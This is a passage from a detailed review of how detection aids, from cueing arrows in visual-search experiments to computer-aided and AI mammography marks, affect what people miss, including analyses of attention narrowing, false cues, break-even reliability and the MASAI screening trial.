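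The strongest hint of harm came from the most effective cue in that experiment, a line drawn from the centre of the screen to the target. People missed more devices with the line than with no cue, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .067), and plausible effects ranged from a 1-point improvement to a 23-point loss. This was also one of several comparisons. In the headset experiment, Warden found no sign that the line caused more narrowing than other cues.

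### How weak the trend is

In all three experiments, people missed somewhat more devices when the aid cued the ordinary target, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Warden calls this a trend towards tunnelling. If cues had no effect, all three differences would be in the predicted direction one time in eight.

When the experiments were pooled, giving 119 participants, cues still made no significant difference to missed devices (*p* = .14). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 percentage point fewer missed devices with cues to 10 points more, centred near 4.5 points more. The standardised effect was 0.12, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Using two cues at once instead of one made almost no difference to missed devices.

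These figures are compatible with either no effect or a modest one. An experiment of the same kind would need roughly 400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the pooled estimate. Showing each person more devices without cues would be a cheaper way to gain precision than recruiting more people. The interval makes a very large average loss unlikely in this task. The 25-point fall in detection of unflagged errors in the break-even example is far outside the interval.

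The experiments could have hidden a larger effect. On the desktop, the device was always within 7 inches of the ordinary target, so a cue that drew people's eyes to the target also brought them near the device. An aid might interfere more with finding targets farther away. In the headset experiment, the device could be farther off, with about three objects between it and the ordinary target, but that experiment had fewer participants.

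The analysis also pooled blocks in which every cue was right with blocks in which 17% of cues were wrong. Yeh and Wickens had found less narrowing with unreliable cues. If that holds generally, including the unreliable blocks would make the measured effect smaller. Warden predicted the same difference, but the pooled comparisons could not test it.

On the desktop and in virtual reality, people who found both objects did so faster when the aid cued the ordinary one. This result is inconclusive because response times exclude the devices that people missed. If cues caused people to miss the devices that take longest to find, the remaining times would be shorter as a result.

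Search times for ordinary targets offer some evidence that people kept looking at unflagged objects. Increasing the number of objects on the desktop from 12 to 37 added 2.4 seconds to the search without a cue and 0.8 seconds with one. If everyone had gone straight to the cued object and stopped, the number of other objects would hardly have mattered. Warden suggests that people were checking other objects or watching for a device. Part of the 0.8 seconds arose because some cues gave only a rough direction or a picture of the target, so people still had to search.

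Another reason not to apply the result directly to proofreading is that the experiments largely leave out reliance on the aid. A missing flag is informative when the aid usually flags errors of that kind. Warden's aid never flagged explosive devices, and participants knew this, so a missing flag gave them no good reason to demand more evidence before reporting a device. The experiments therefore mainly test whether flags attract attention or end a search too soon. An editor whose software usually catches wrong dates has a reason to trust an unshaded date, so the software could increase missed errors more than Warden's aid did.

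Even a small increase in missed unflagged targets can matter if those targets are serious enough. On the desktop, cues prevented about 9 errors per 100 ordinary targets. Devices appeared on one trial in six, and the cues caused an estimated 4 extra misses per 100 devices. Over 600 trials, the cues would prevent about 54 ordinary errors and cause about 4 extra missed devices. If that estimate is right, the cues do more harm than good once missing a device is about 13 times as bad as missing an ordinary target, which it could easily be if the device is a bomb.

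### Following a cue to the wrong object

The evidence about wrong cues is much stronger. Warden and colleagues seated 56 people, one at a time, in front of 48 objects made of coloured toy bricks and placed on a shelf, on tables and on the floor. Each participant wore an augmented-reality headset, studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for it. They searched with no cue and with three kinds of cue: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or a picture of the object that stayed in view.

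For half the participants, the aid was always right. For the other half, it failed on 2 of the 12 trials with each kind of cue. On those trials, a similar object replaced the target in the room, and the arrow and the map indicated that object. The correct response was to select a blue practice block, which meant that the target was absent.

When the cue was right, people using the arrow chose correctly 89% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 13% of the time, which amounts to about 7 of 56 trials. The map gave nearly the same result. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. (The paper also gives 57% for correct answers with the picture on these trials, but 43% agrees with its finding that people resisted the error on 23% of trials across all three cues.)

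These results partly support the prediction that an arrow fixed to an object would mislead people most. The arrow misled people more than the picture did, but the map, which is less immersive, misled them just as much as the arrow. Both the arrow and the map single out one object and leave people to compare it with a fading memory of the target, whereas the picture allows a direct comparison.

The comparison with the picture cue has a flaw. On the trials counted as picture failures, the picture still showed the correct target, but the target was missing from the room and nothing pointed to the lookalike. People still chose a wrong object on 57% of these trials, so not all of the 87% error rate with the arrow is due to the arrow. The 30-percentage-point difference is a better rough estimate of what pointing added, although the picture also made checking easier.

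Warden and colleagues make a different adjustment. They treat the error rate without cues, about 30%, as the errors people would have made anyway, and attribute most of the rest to blind acceptance of the aid. But that rate comes from all unaided trials, not from matched trials in which a lookalike had replaced the target, and rejecting a lookalike may be harder than finding a target that is there.

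People who correctly rejected the arrow's suggestion took 41 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 11, which suggests that most people who followed a wrong arrow checked it only briefly, if at all. With the picture, the times were 52 and 38 seconds. The instructions asked for both speed and accuracy without saying how much an error mattered, so the results cannot establish whether 30 more seconds of checking would have been worthwhile.

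People did not always follow the aid blindly. Participants whose arrow was always right, and who had been told so, were 92% accurate, although they could have reached 100% by selecting whatever the arrow pointed to.

The experiment shows how readily people accept a false flag when the flagged object looks plausible. It does not measure how often they miss unflagged targets elsewhere in the room, because there was no target in the room on the trials with a wrong cue.

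Warden's later experiments also used wrong cues, but in the desktop and headset experiments the true target remained in the scene. In the desktop experiment, the error rate was 3% with a right cue, 13% with no cue and 25% with a wrong cue. Each scene had one ordinary target, so choosing the wrong object also meant missing the target. People therefore missed it nearly twice as often with a wrong cue as with no cue.

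The error rate was still far below the 87% in the toy-brick experiment. That experiment had replaced the target with an object built to resemble it, whereas the desktop aid cued another object already in the scene. A false flag probably causes more errors when the flagged item could pass for a real target. For an editor, such an item would be a shaded sentence that sounds wrong but is correct.

People also made more errors with correct cues when the aid was sometimes wrong, perhaps because they second-guessed it. In virtual reality, the error rate was 10% with perfectly reliable cues. With unreliable cues, it was 21% overall and 13% on the five-sixths of trials where the cue was correct. Those trials account for about a quarter of the added errors, and trials with wrong cues account for the rest.

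Some researchers expect that the more an aid helps when it is right, the more it hurts when it is wrong, a pattern they call the lumberjack effect. Warden tested this by comparing single cues with pairs, such as one arrow giving the general direction and another hovering over the object. Searches were more accurate with pairs than with single cues when the cues were right. When the cues were wrong, pairs produced more errors in the pooled data, but the standardised difference was only 0.15. In virtual reality, a line leading directly to an object was not significantly more misleading than an arrow showing only a general direction. The effect may be real, but it is much smaller here than the contrast between the arrow and the picture suggested.

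### What the 70% figure means

Warden cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon for the claim that people do worse with an aid than without one once its reliability falls to about 70%. This threshold describes performance on the task as a whole, and Warden's own results suggest that it varies a great deal, so designers could be misled if they used it as a safety limit.

Let *r* be the error rate when the cue is right, *w* the rate when it is wrong and *u* the rate with no cue. If people respond to right and wrong cues in the same way however often the aid fails, it breaks even at a reliability of

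(*w* − *u*)/(*w* − *r*)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average results of three experiments.

| Task | Errors with a right cue | Errors with a wrong cue | Errors with no cue | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bricks with an arrow (Warden and colleagues) | 11% | 87% | 35% | 68% |
| Desktop scenes (Warden) | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.2% | 52% |
| Virtual reality (Warden) | 13.1% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 23% |

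The toy-brick result is close to 70%, but the virtual-reality result is far from it. Unaided search in virtual reality was so poor that a wrong cue added only about 10 percentage points to the error rate, while a correct one removed 34. An aid could therefore be wrong most of the time and still lower the overall error rate. In practice, people would probably stop following such an aid, so this calculation is not a forecast. It shows that the break-even point depends on how well people search alone and how easily a wrong cue misleads them.

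In these experiments, reliability was the share of cues that pointed to the right object. For an aid that marks up a document, the natural equivalent is the share of all items it classifies correctly, including the sound ones it leaves unflagged. In the example with 1,000 lines and 20 errors, the aid with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate classifies 947 lines correctly, so its reliability is about 95%, compared with 98% for software that never flags anything.

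An aid can therefore be far more than 70% accurate and still reduce the number of errors people find. If the hit rate in that example falls to 50%, the aid still classifies 94% of lines correctly, because errors are rare and most of its correct classifications are error-free lines it left unflagged. Under the assumptions used earlier to find the break-even hit rate, the share of errors readers find is 2.5 percentage points lower with this aid than without it.

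A single reliability figure also doesn't show which mistakes the aid makes. In the toy-brick experiment, a wrong arrow was only a false alarm. The uncued explosive devices were only aid misses. A wrong cue on the desktop was both, since the aid marked a sound object and left the real target unmarked. The person needs to respond differently to each kind of failure, and an aid that is 83% reliable could make any mixture of them.

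Separating the effects of false alarms and misses requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other constant. Wiczorek and colleagues did part of this, but used explicit "no threat" signals instead of leaving items unmarked. Warden lists the difference between false alarms and misses as a question for future work. For studying attention narrowing, the most useful experiment would keep the false flags the same, vary how many targets the aid leaves unmarked, and include enough unaided trials to measure how often people miss those same targets without the aid.

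## Controlled experiments with marked X-ray images

A 2001 mammography experiment comes close to that design. The participants were radiologists, and the aid was computer-aided detection, software that marks possible tumours on mammograms.

*Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas* (Gur, 2002) reprints papers by a University of Pittsburgh group that built programs to mark suspicious regions on mammograms. Their program for masses, or lumps, first picks out about 24 regions per image. Tests of contrast and shape reduce these to between four and five. A neural network then scores each remaining region on features such as size, contrast and roundness, and the program marks those that score above a threshold. The program can discard a real tumour during this process, particularly if the tumour is small or faint. Radiologists also find such tumours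 harder to detect, so the software's misses are likely to include many that are hard for people too.

Mammograms suit these experiments because researchers can establish the right answers in advance. A biopsy confirms what an abnormality was, and later examinations confirm that a normal breast was normal. The researchers also know where the software placed its marks, so they can count misses separately for marked and unmarked cancers. Ideally they also record where the reader thought the cancer was. If readers answer only "cancer" or "no cancer", someone who overlooks a tumour but accepts a false mark elsewhere gets credit for finding it.

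### Varying hits and false marks separately

Zheng, Ganott and colleagues (2001) describe the experiment in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, one of the papers that Gur reprints. Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a monitor. The cases contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. About 70% of these 95 abnormalities were malignant. Thirty-five cases contained no abnormality.

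Each radiologist read every case five times, with at least ten days between readings of the same case. One reading had no marks, and the other four each used a different version of the aid. The versions marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks on each image. The marks appeared with the image, but radiologists could hide and restore them. Radiologists clicked on anything suspicious, and they got credit only if they clicked on the right spot.

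A computer program chose at random which abnormalities to mark, so the unmarked ones were, on average, no harder to detect than the marked ones, whereas those a real aid misses may be unusually hard. However, random misses cannot show what happens when an aid repeatedly overlooks one kind of cancer.

The radiologists did better with the best version of the aid, which marked 90% of abnormalities and made few false marks, than they did alone. Their performance fell as the aid got worse, and Gadala and colleagues note that the radiologists sometimes did better with no aid. Radiologists found about 60% of the microcalcification clusters without marks, about the same with the versions that marked 50% of abnormalities, and about 75% with those that marked 90%. Additional false marks harmed the detection of masses more than the detection of clusters, possibly because most false marks were for masses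 (324 of the 419 in the versions with many false marks).

The 50% versions each left 47 abnormalities unmarked. Radiologists missed an average of 14.4 of these (31%) with few false marks and 18.0 (38%) with many, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .16). The 90% versions each left only 10 abnormalities unmarked, so no radiologist could miss more than 10 in unmarked areas.

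Zheng and colleagues report that misses in unmarked areas rose significantly when the aid's hit rate fell from 90% to 50%. That increase is weak evidence of how carefully the radiologists looked, because there were nearly five times as many unmarked abnormalities to miss. Comparing each reading with the same radiologist's reading of the same case without marks is more useful. With the 50% versions of the aid, about 30% of the abnormalities that radiologists missed in unmarked areas were ones they had found unaided, or four or five per radiologist. With the 90% versions, the share was below 6%, or less than one per radiologist.

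Those four or five abnormalities are an upper limit on the average harm. Radiologists change their minds between readings for reasons unrelated to the marks, and they may also have found some unmarked abnormalities that they had missed when working alone, which would offset the losses. The 50% versions therefore lowered detection in unmarked areas by roughly 10 percentage points at most.

False marks seem to have contributed to the loss. With more false marks, radiologists missed significantly more of the unmarked abnormalities they had found unaided (*p* = .03). Gadala and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that extra false marks make people miss more in unmarked areas. This result supports their claim, but the result for total misses is too uncertain to support it.

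The comparison between the 90% and 50% versions goes against the expectation that each miss by a better aid is more dangerous. If radiologists had adjusted to the quality of each version, they should have overlooked more of the abnormalities that the 90% versions left unmarked. But they read only 30 cases in a session, which gave them little time to learn how often a particular version failed. With only 10 unmarked abnormalities, chosen at random, some could also have been unusually hard ones that radiologists would have missed with or without marks.

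The marks affected detection more than diagnosis. Once radiologists had found an abnormality, they judged whether it was malignant about equally well in all five conditions, scoring between 0.68 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) used the same settings with a radiologist who ignored every marked region and reported only abnormalities elsewhere. This reader found 76% of the abnormalities without marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones with marks present. More false marks again made detection worse. Accepting marks too readily is an unlikely explanation because the reader wasn't using them, so the loss suggests that marks distract people. The reader may also have required stronger evidence in the unmarked areas, knowing that the aid had not marked them. The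 study had only one reader, and with the 90% versions each unmarked abnormality accounted for 10 percentage points of the detection rate.

### How much of the image people search

The Pittsburgh experiments recorded what radiologists reported but not where they looked. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked eye movements in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* According to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, 47 observers took part in two experiments. In each, half worked without an aid and half used one that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the non-target objects.

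In the first experiment, observers without the aid found 81% of the targets. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports that observers with the aid found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. If the marked and unmarked targets were equally hard to find, the aid raised the chance of finding a marked target by 16 percentage points and lowered the chance of finding an unmarked one by 25.

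Because the aid marked three-quarters of the targets, its users still found about 87% of all targets, 6 points more than people working alone. If the gains on marked targets and the losses on unmarked ones stayed the same, an aid that marked about 61% of targets would break even. The 25-point loss on unmarked targets is as large as the one in the earlier break-even example and more than twice the ceiling for the Pittsburgh radiologists. This estimate of the loss is imprecise because each group had only about a dozen people, and the aided and unaided observers were different people.

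In both experiments, people with the aid looked at a smaller share of the image. Early stopping predicts this, and so does attention narrowing if the marks keep drawing people back. But the aid had a weaker effect on detection in the second experiment, so covering less of the image doesn't always mean missing many more targets. Some of the area people skipped may have been easy to rule out.

Drew and colleagues concluded that an aid can give people "a sense of certainty" that leads to incomplete search. Eye tracking can confirm that the search was less complete, but not that certainty was the reason, because a person who distrusts the marks and keeps glancing at them would also have less time for the rest of the image.

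### Rare cancers and newly trained readers

Targets were far more common in the Pittsburgh cases than cancers are in screening, where fewer than 1% of women have one. Studying rare targets takes thousands of readings, which few radiologists have time for. Kunar and colleagues (2017) therefore trained people with no medical background to find cancers in mammograms. They compared performance without an aid to performance when the aid marked the cancer, left it unmarked, or marked the wrong place.

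Participants missed very few cancers that had a correct mark. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe how participants missed a large proportion of cancers when the aid left the cancer unmarked or marked a harmless area instead, and missed more of these cancers than when they had no aid. False marks on normal images also led people to report cancers that were not there. Kunar and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance.

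*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) repeated these conditions in a later experiment with 20 participants and 1,000 images. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark. Of the 900 normal images, 225 had a mark and 675 had none. These proportions show how much a sensible reader should change their behaviour depending on whether an image is marked.

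Overall, 10% of images contained a cancer. The rate was 2.9% (20 of 695) among images with no mark and 8.2% (20 of 245) among images with only a false mark. A missing mark is therefore good evidence that an image is normal, but a false mark is hardly evidence at all. A person who looks at a falsely marked spot and finds nothing there should keep searching almost as thoroughly as they would without the aid.

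The Bayesian reader from the earlier examples has a *d*′ of 2 and finds 84% of targets without the aid. If this reader knows how often the aid fails and can recognise false marks, the best strategy lowers detection to 63% on images with no mark, but only to 81% on images with a false mark. A large increase in misses on falsely marked images would therefore be hard to justify as a sensible response to the aid's record. Attention narrowing, or people ending their search once they have dealt with the mark, would explain it better.

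Participants in this kind of experiment answer only "present" or "absent", so those who believe a false mark are credited with finding a cancer they overlooked. The recorded rate of overlooked cancers on falsely marked images is therefore too low. The problem is smaller for images with no mark.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) had participants search for a T among Ls instead of reading mammograms, and varied how common the target was. According to Kunar, incorrect cues did more harm when targets were rare. This matters for real screening because most tests with radiologists use sets in which cancers are common.

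### Warnings without a location

A box on a mammogram both warns the reader that the image may contain a cancer and draws the reader's eyes to one place. Research on airport luggage screening distinguishes direct cues, which mark a place on the X-ray of a bag, from indirect cues, which only warn that the bag may contain something dangerous. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) compared the two in a screening task in which the aid sometimes failed.

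The comparison is useful because the two designs differ only when the aid responds. If a bag contains a knife and the aid gives no warning, the screener sees a plain X-ray with either design, so no mark can draw attention away from the knife. If screeners miss more such knives than they would without an aid, the cause must be what they have come to expect or how they have learned to search.

Suppose instead that the aid responds to a harmless umbrella in a bag that also contains a knife. A direct cue points the screener to the umbrella, and after ruling it out, the screener may clear the bag. An indirect cue doesn't single out an object, so the screener has to search the whole bag, and the false alarm could even help them find the knife.

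By this reasoning, the experiments of Kunar and colleagues suggest that over-reliance does not depend on a mark drawing the viewer's attention, since people missed more cancers on images with no mark. But those participants had seen boxes on other images and may have learned to search by looking for boxes. An experiment without any location marks would be a better test.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, did this with mammograms. Their aid displayed a message beside the image instead of drawing a box on it. They ran four experiments with 36 to 39 participants each, recruited from a university panel. Participants judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid gave a warning for 20 of the cancers and for 90 of the 270 normal images, so its hit rate was 67% and its false-alarm rate 33%. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

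The experiments differed in the wording of the message and in what appeared when the aid found nothing.

| Experiment | Warning | When the aid found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, participants missed more cancers on images without a warning than on images with one. They were also less willing to report a cancer on these images, but their ability to tell cancers from normal tissue did not differ significantly overall. This pattern would be expected if participants required stronger evidence to report a cancer when there was no warning. Patterson and Kunar conclude that over-reliance can occur without a location mark.

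That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is limited because none of the experiments included a condition with no aid. People could have found more cancers on images with a warning because the warnings helped them, because the lack of a warning on other images led them to miss cancers, or both. Patterson and Kunar suggest adding a no-aid condition in future, at least for the experiments with a message on every image.

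Comparing no message with an explicit all-clear avoids this problem, because it varies what people see when the aid finds nothing. Participants missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message, and the gap in misses between images with and without a warning was larger. Reading "Cancer Absent" seems to have reassured people more than seeing no message. The groups contained different people but saw the same images.

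When the aid simply showed no warning, the results conflict. In the first experiment, participants missed more cancers without a warning than with one, as expected if they over-relied on the aid. In the second, they missed more with a warning than without one. Patterson and Kunar considered whether the word "likely" made people second-guess correct warnings, but the same wording did not have this effect in the fourth experiment, and they could not explain the result. Each participant saw only 10 cancers without a warning, so individual miss rates were imprecise.

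An unmarked paragraph in a document is more like the silent version. The explicit version is like a program that puts a green tick beside every paragraph where it detects no error, which should lead people to rely on it more. Experiments with an all-clear signal, including the one by Wiczorek and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much people rely on the absence of a flag.

Some reliance on the aid would also be reasonable here, because the absence of a warning halves the odds of a cancer. The same Bayesian reader should find about 74% of cancers on images without a warning, 10 percentage points less than when reading unaided, so a loss of that size would not be evidence of complacency.

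### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

Professional readers have years of practice and can recognise many false marks immediately. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found in *Clinically missed cancer* that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of an aid's prompts, although the aid helped them reduce errors. But a radiologist can dismiss most marks and still assume that an area without one is probably normal.

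In a study led by Taplin, radiologists read 341 screening mammograms, selected from more than 56,000, with and without an aid. When the aid left a visible lesion unmarked, they were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it, Patient Care Online reported. Taplin suggested that the radiologists may have believed the aid's interpretation over their own.

The British studies by Alberdi and colleagues and by Povyakalo and colleagues, described earlier, also found signs of harm among professional readers. In the second, a reanalysis of a trial, the harm appeared among the best readers and with the harder cancers.

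Gadala and colleagues explain why skill makes readers more vulnerable when the aid shows no mark. A less able reader would miss a very difficult cancer anyway, so the absence of a mark does no further harm. A more able reader may notice something suspicious, hesitate, and then dismiss it because it isn't marked.

Suppose the aid fails to mark 20 difficult cancers. Without the aid, a highly skilled reader would report 10 of them but feel unsure about 5 of those 10. If this reader dismisses the 5 doubtful ones because they are unmarked, detection falls from 50% to 25%. A weaker reader who would report only 2 of the 20 without the aid can lose at most 10 percentage points, even by dismissing both.

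If this explanation is right, eye tracking should show that skilled readers look for a long time at the cancers they fail to report. The reanalysis is consistent with this explanation but did not test it. Gadala and colleagues point to a similar pattern in spell-checking, where more able users' performance also fell more on errors the aid had missed.

However, Gadala and colleagues cite work in which inexperienced users were especially prone to errors caused by an aid, perhaps because they were less confident or less able to recognise its mistakes. The two findings are compatible because experience is different from ability, and accepting a false mark is a different error from dismissing a suspicion because there is no mark. A novice may be more likely to accept a false mark, while an expert has more suspicions to dismiss when a mark is absent.

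The distinction affects how a hospital might divide its work. Patterson and Kunar discuss a proposal to send the cases an aid flags to experienced readers and the rest to less experienced staff. They object that less experienced readers may depend more on the aid and miss the cancers it failed to flag. If the British reanalysis is right, weaker readers would miss many of the difficult cancers even without depending on the aid. The proposal looks risky for cancer screening in either case.

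### Test conditions and ordinary reading

Radiologists have few chances to see an aid miss a cancer during screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid marks 80% of the cancers, it leaves one cancer unmarked in every 1,000 screenings. Alberdi and colleagues' set had 20 unmarked cancers in 60 cases. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 71% of cases contained at least one abnormality.

Readers know that test sets contain many cancers, so they call back more women. In a separate test of a system for sending mammograms over telephone lines, Gur asked five radiologists to read 310 ordinary screening cases. In the clinic, 13.5% of these women had been called back for more tests. The radiologists in the test would have called back 39% on average, and one of them 55%. Gur attributes this partly to the fact that the radiologists knew their decisions would not affect any patient, and partly to their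 assumption that the set contained many subtle cancers. They also lacked the earlier images and reports they would normally consult.

People who are this ready to report a cancer will catch some unmarked ones that they would let pass in the clinic. Tests with radiologists may therefore understate how often they miss unmarked cancers in ordinary work. It is less clear whether the tests also understate the harm done by the aid, because the same readiness raises detection without it too. The letter-search experiment suggests that they do understate it, since wrong cues did more harm when targets were rare.

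Experiments with students can use rarer targets and more participants, but they simplify the task. Kunar used only four cancers, pasted onto normal mammograms so that each was clearly visible to anyone who looked straight at it. Participants could learn what these looked like in a short training session. Their misses are probably better evidence of where people search and when they stop than of how skilled radiologists judge faint, ambiguous shapes. Students may also be more tempted to rely on the aid because missing a pasted cancer harms nobody.

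When targets are rare, an experiment yields little data on the most important cases, those where the aid fails to mark a target. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, only 12 of the 200 images contained a cancer. An aid that marked three-quarters of the cancers would leave each participant with three unmarked ones.

Some evidence suggests that professionals have similar difficulty finding rare targets. Kunar describes a study in which Evans and colleagues inserted a mammogram with a known cancer into normal clinical reading, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time. This supports using students to study rare targets in general, but it does not show that students and radiologists respond alike to an aid. The Pittsburgh and British studies are better evidence on that question.

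The Pittsburgh radiologists and most of Kunar's participants also saw the marks as soon as the image appeared, whereas American regulations require radiologists to read the image alone before they turn the aid on. That order should in principle prevent most of the harm if readers search the whole image first, but Du-Crow and colleagues, whose eye-tracking study Kunar describes, found that people covered less of the image in that first reading than they did when no aid was available. Since no marks were on the screen to distract them, they may have searched less because they knew the software would check the image afterwards.

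## Marking aids in clinical use

American hospitals have used marking aids since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration approved the technology for mammograms. Clinical data avoid two weaknesses of the experiments, in which cancers are unrealistically common and missing one harms nobody. But the large American studies recorded only whether radiologists used an aid and whether the woman turned out to have cancer, not where the aid had placed its marks. A drop in the detection of unmarked cancers would therefore be visible only if it was large enough to affect the overall detection rate.

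### Older aids in American screening

The first large study covered 429,345 mammograms read at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted an aid during that time, and the researchers compared those facilities' results before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them read with an aid. In both studies, sensitivity was the share of women diagnosed with cancer within about a year whose mammogram the radiologist had judged suspicious.

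| Comparison | Sensitivity without aid | Sensitivity with aid | Specificity without aid | Specificity with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All radiologists (Lehman and colleagues) | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| 107 radiologists who read both ways (Lehman and colleagues) | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

At the seven facilities, the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the fall in specificity was. Biopsies increased by a fifth. NEJM Clinician summarises a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, in which sensitivity did not change and specificity fell only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.4%.

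The seven facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after they adopted the aid. If the aid left a fifth of those cancers unmarked, and radiologists became 25 percentage points less likely to find the unmarked cancers, they would have missed about 8 more. That would lower overall sensitivity by 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with the aid ran from 77% to 89%, so the study could not rule out such a loss.

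These aids were good at marking calcifications, often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. After adoption, the seven facilities found 34% more of these early cancers per mammogram and 12% fewer invasive ones. An aid that helped readers find the cancers it marked but harmed detection of others could produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because neither change was statistically significant on its own. Lehman and colleagues also found more of the early cancers with an aid, but almost the same rate of invasive cancers (2.9 per 1,000 mammograms with an aid and 3.0 without).

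The strongest sign of harm in the clinical data comes from Lehman and colleagues' comparison of the same radiologists reading with and without the aid. Among the 107 radiologists who did both, the odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower with the aid (confidence interval 3% to 71% lower). Lehman and colleagues were concerned by this and pointed to Taplin's finding about unmarked lesions, but they urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

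The 6-point drop is rather large for neglect of unmarked cancers to explain. Even if radiologists became 25 points less likely to find those cancers, as in the earlier break-even example, overall sensitivity would fall by 6 points only if the aid failed to mark a quarter of all cancers and gave no help with the rest. Other differences probably contributed. The radiologists used the aid at some sites and not at others, and Lehman and colleagues note that they may have used it for harder mammograms. The group without the aid was also small. Its 45,990 mammograms would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate, so the gap amounts to about 15 cancers.

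### Had the aid marked the cancers that readers missed?

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested an older aid on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, from women later found to have cancer. The 31 cancers were interval cancers, meaning they were diagnosed between screening rounds. The aid marked the site of the cancer in 16 of them. It marked 10 of the 11 classed as false negatives but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs. (These two counts sum to 15, not 16.) An aid like this could therefore prompt a second look at most of the obvious oversights, but it would leave most of the subtle cancers unmarked.

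Nineteen radiologists then read these cases with and without the aid, mixed with 89 normal ones. They identified cancer in 42% of readings with the aid and 32% without it, but called back more healthy women when using it. Seventeen of the 19 found more cancers with the aid. These totals do not show how the radiologists did on the 15 cancers that the aid had left unmarked.

AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a study of a current AI system that covered 531 cancers screening eventually found. For 122 of them (23%), the AI gave its top risk score to the examination two rounds earlier, about four years before diagnosis. Many of the other cancers may not have been visible then. A high score for a whole examination also doesn't mean the AI would have marked the right spot.

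### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on current AI comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

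In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The AI also marked suspicious places, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more, roughly 30% of the total. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but they read each image without the marks first and turned them on at the end.

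Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. It also required 44% fewer readings, with no significant increase in false positives.

Interval cancers are a better guide to what radiologists missed than the number of cancers found at screening, since some of the additional cancers found might have grown slowly and caused no trouble before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. NE Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, and the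 confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard, but did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, which would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if interval cancers had stayed at 93. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from extra detections, and the rest came from fewer interval cancers.

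These are good results for the screening method as a whole, but they do not show how well radiologists searched the places the AI left unmarked, because the two groups differed in several ways. Most examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two. Radiologists knew the risk scores, and Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false. Any of these differences could have changed the number of cancers found, whether or not the marks had an effect.

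Reading the image before turning on the marks should limit attention narrowing, but it cannot prevent reliance on the score. A low score could reassure radiologists much as the "Cancer Absent" message seemed to reassure people in Patterson and Kunar's experiments. Sorting also makes cancers much rarer among the low-scoring examinations. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, about one in 18 examinations with a score of 10 contained a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 1,200 of the rest. Because of the prevalence effect, radiologists may miss a larger share of the cancers on the low-scoring list. These misses would be hard to detect in the results because so few cancers are on that list.

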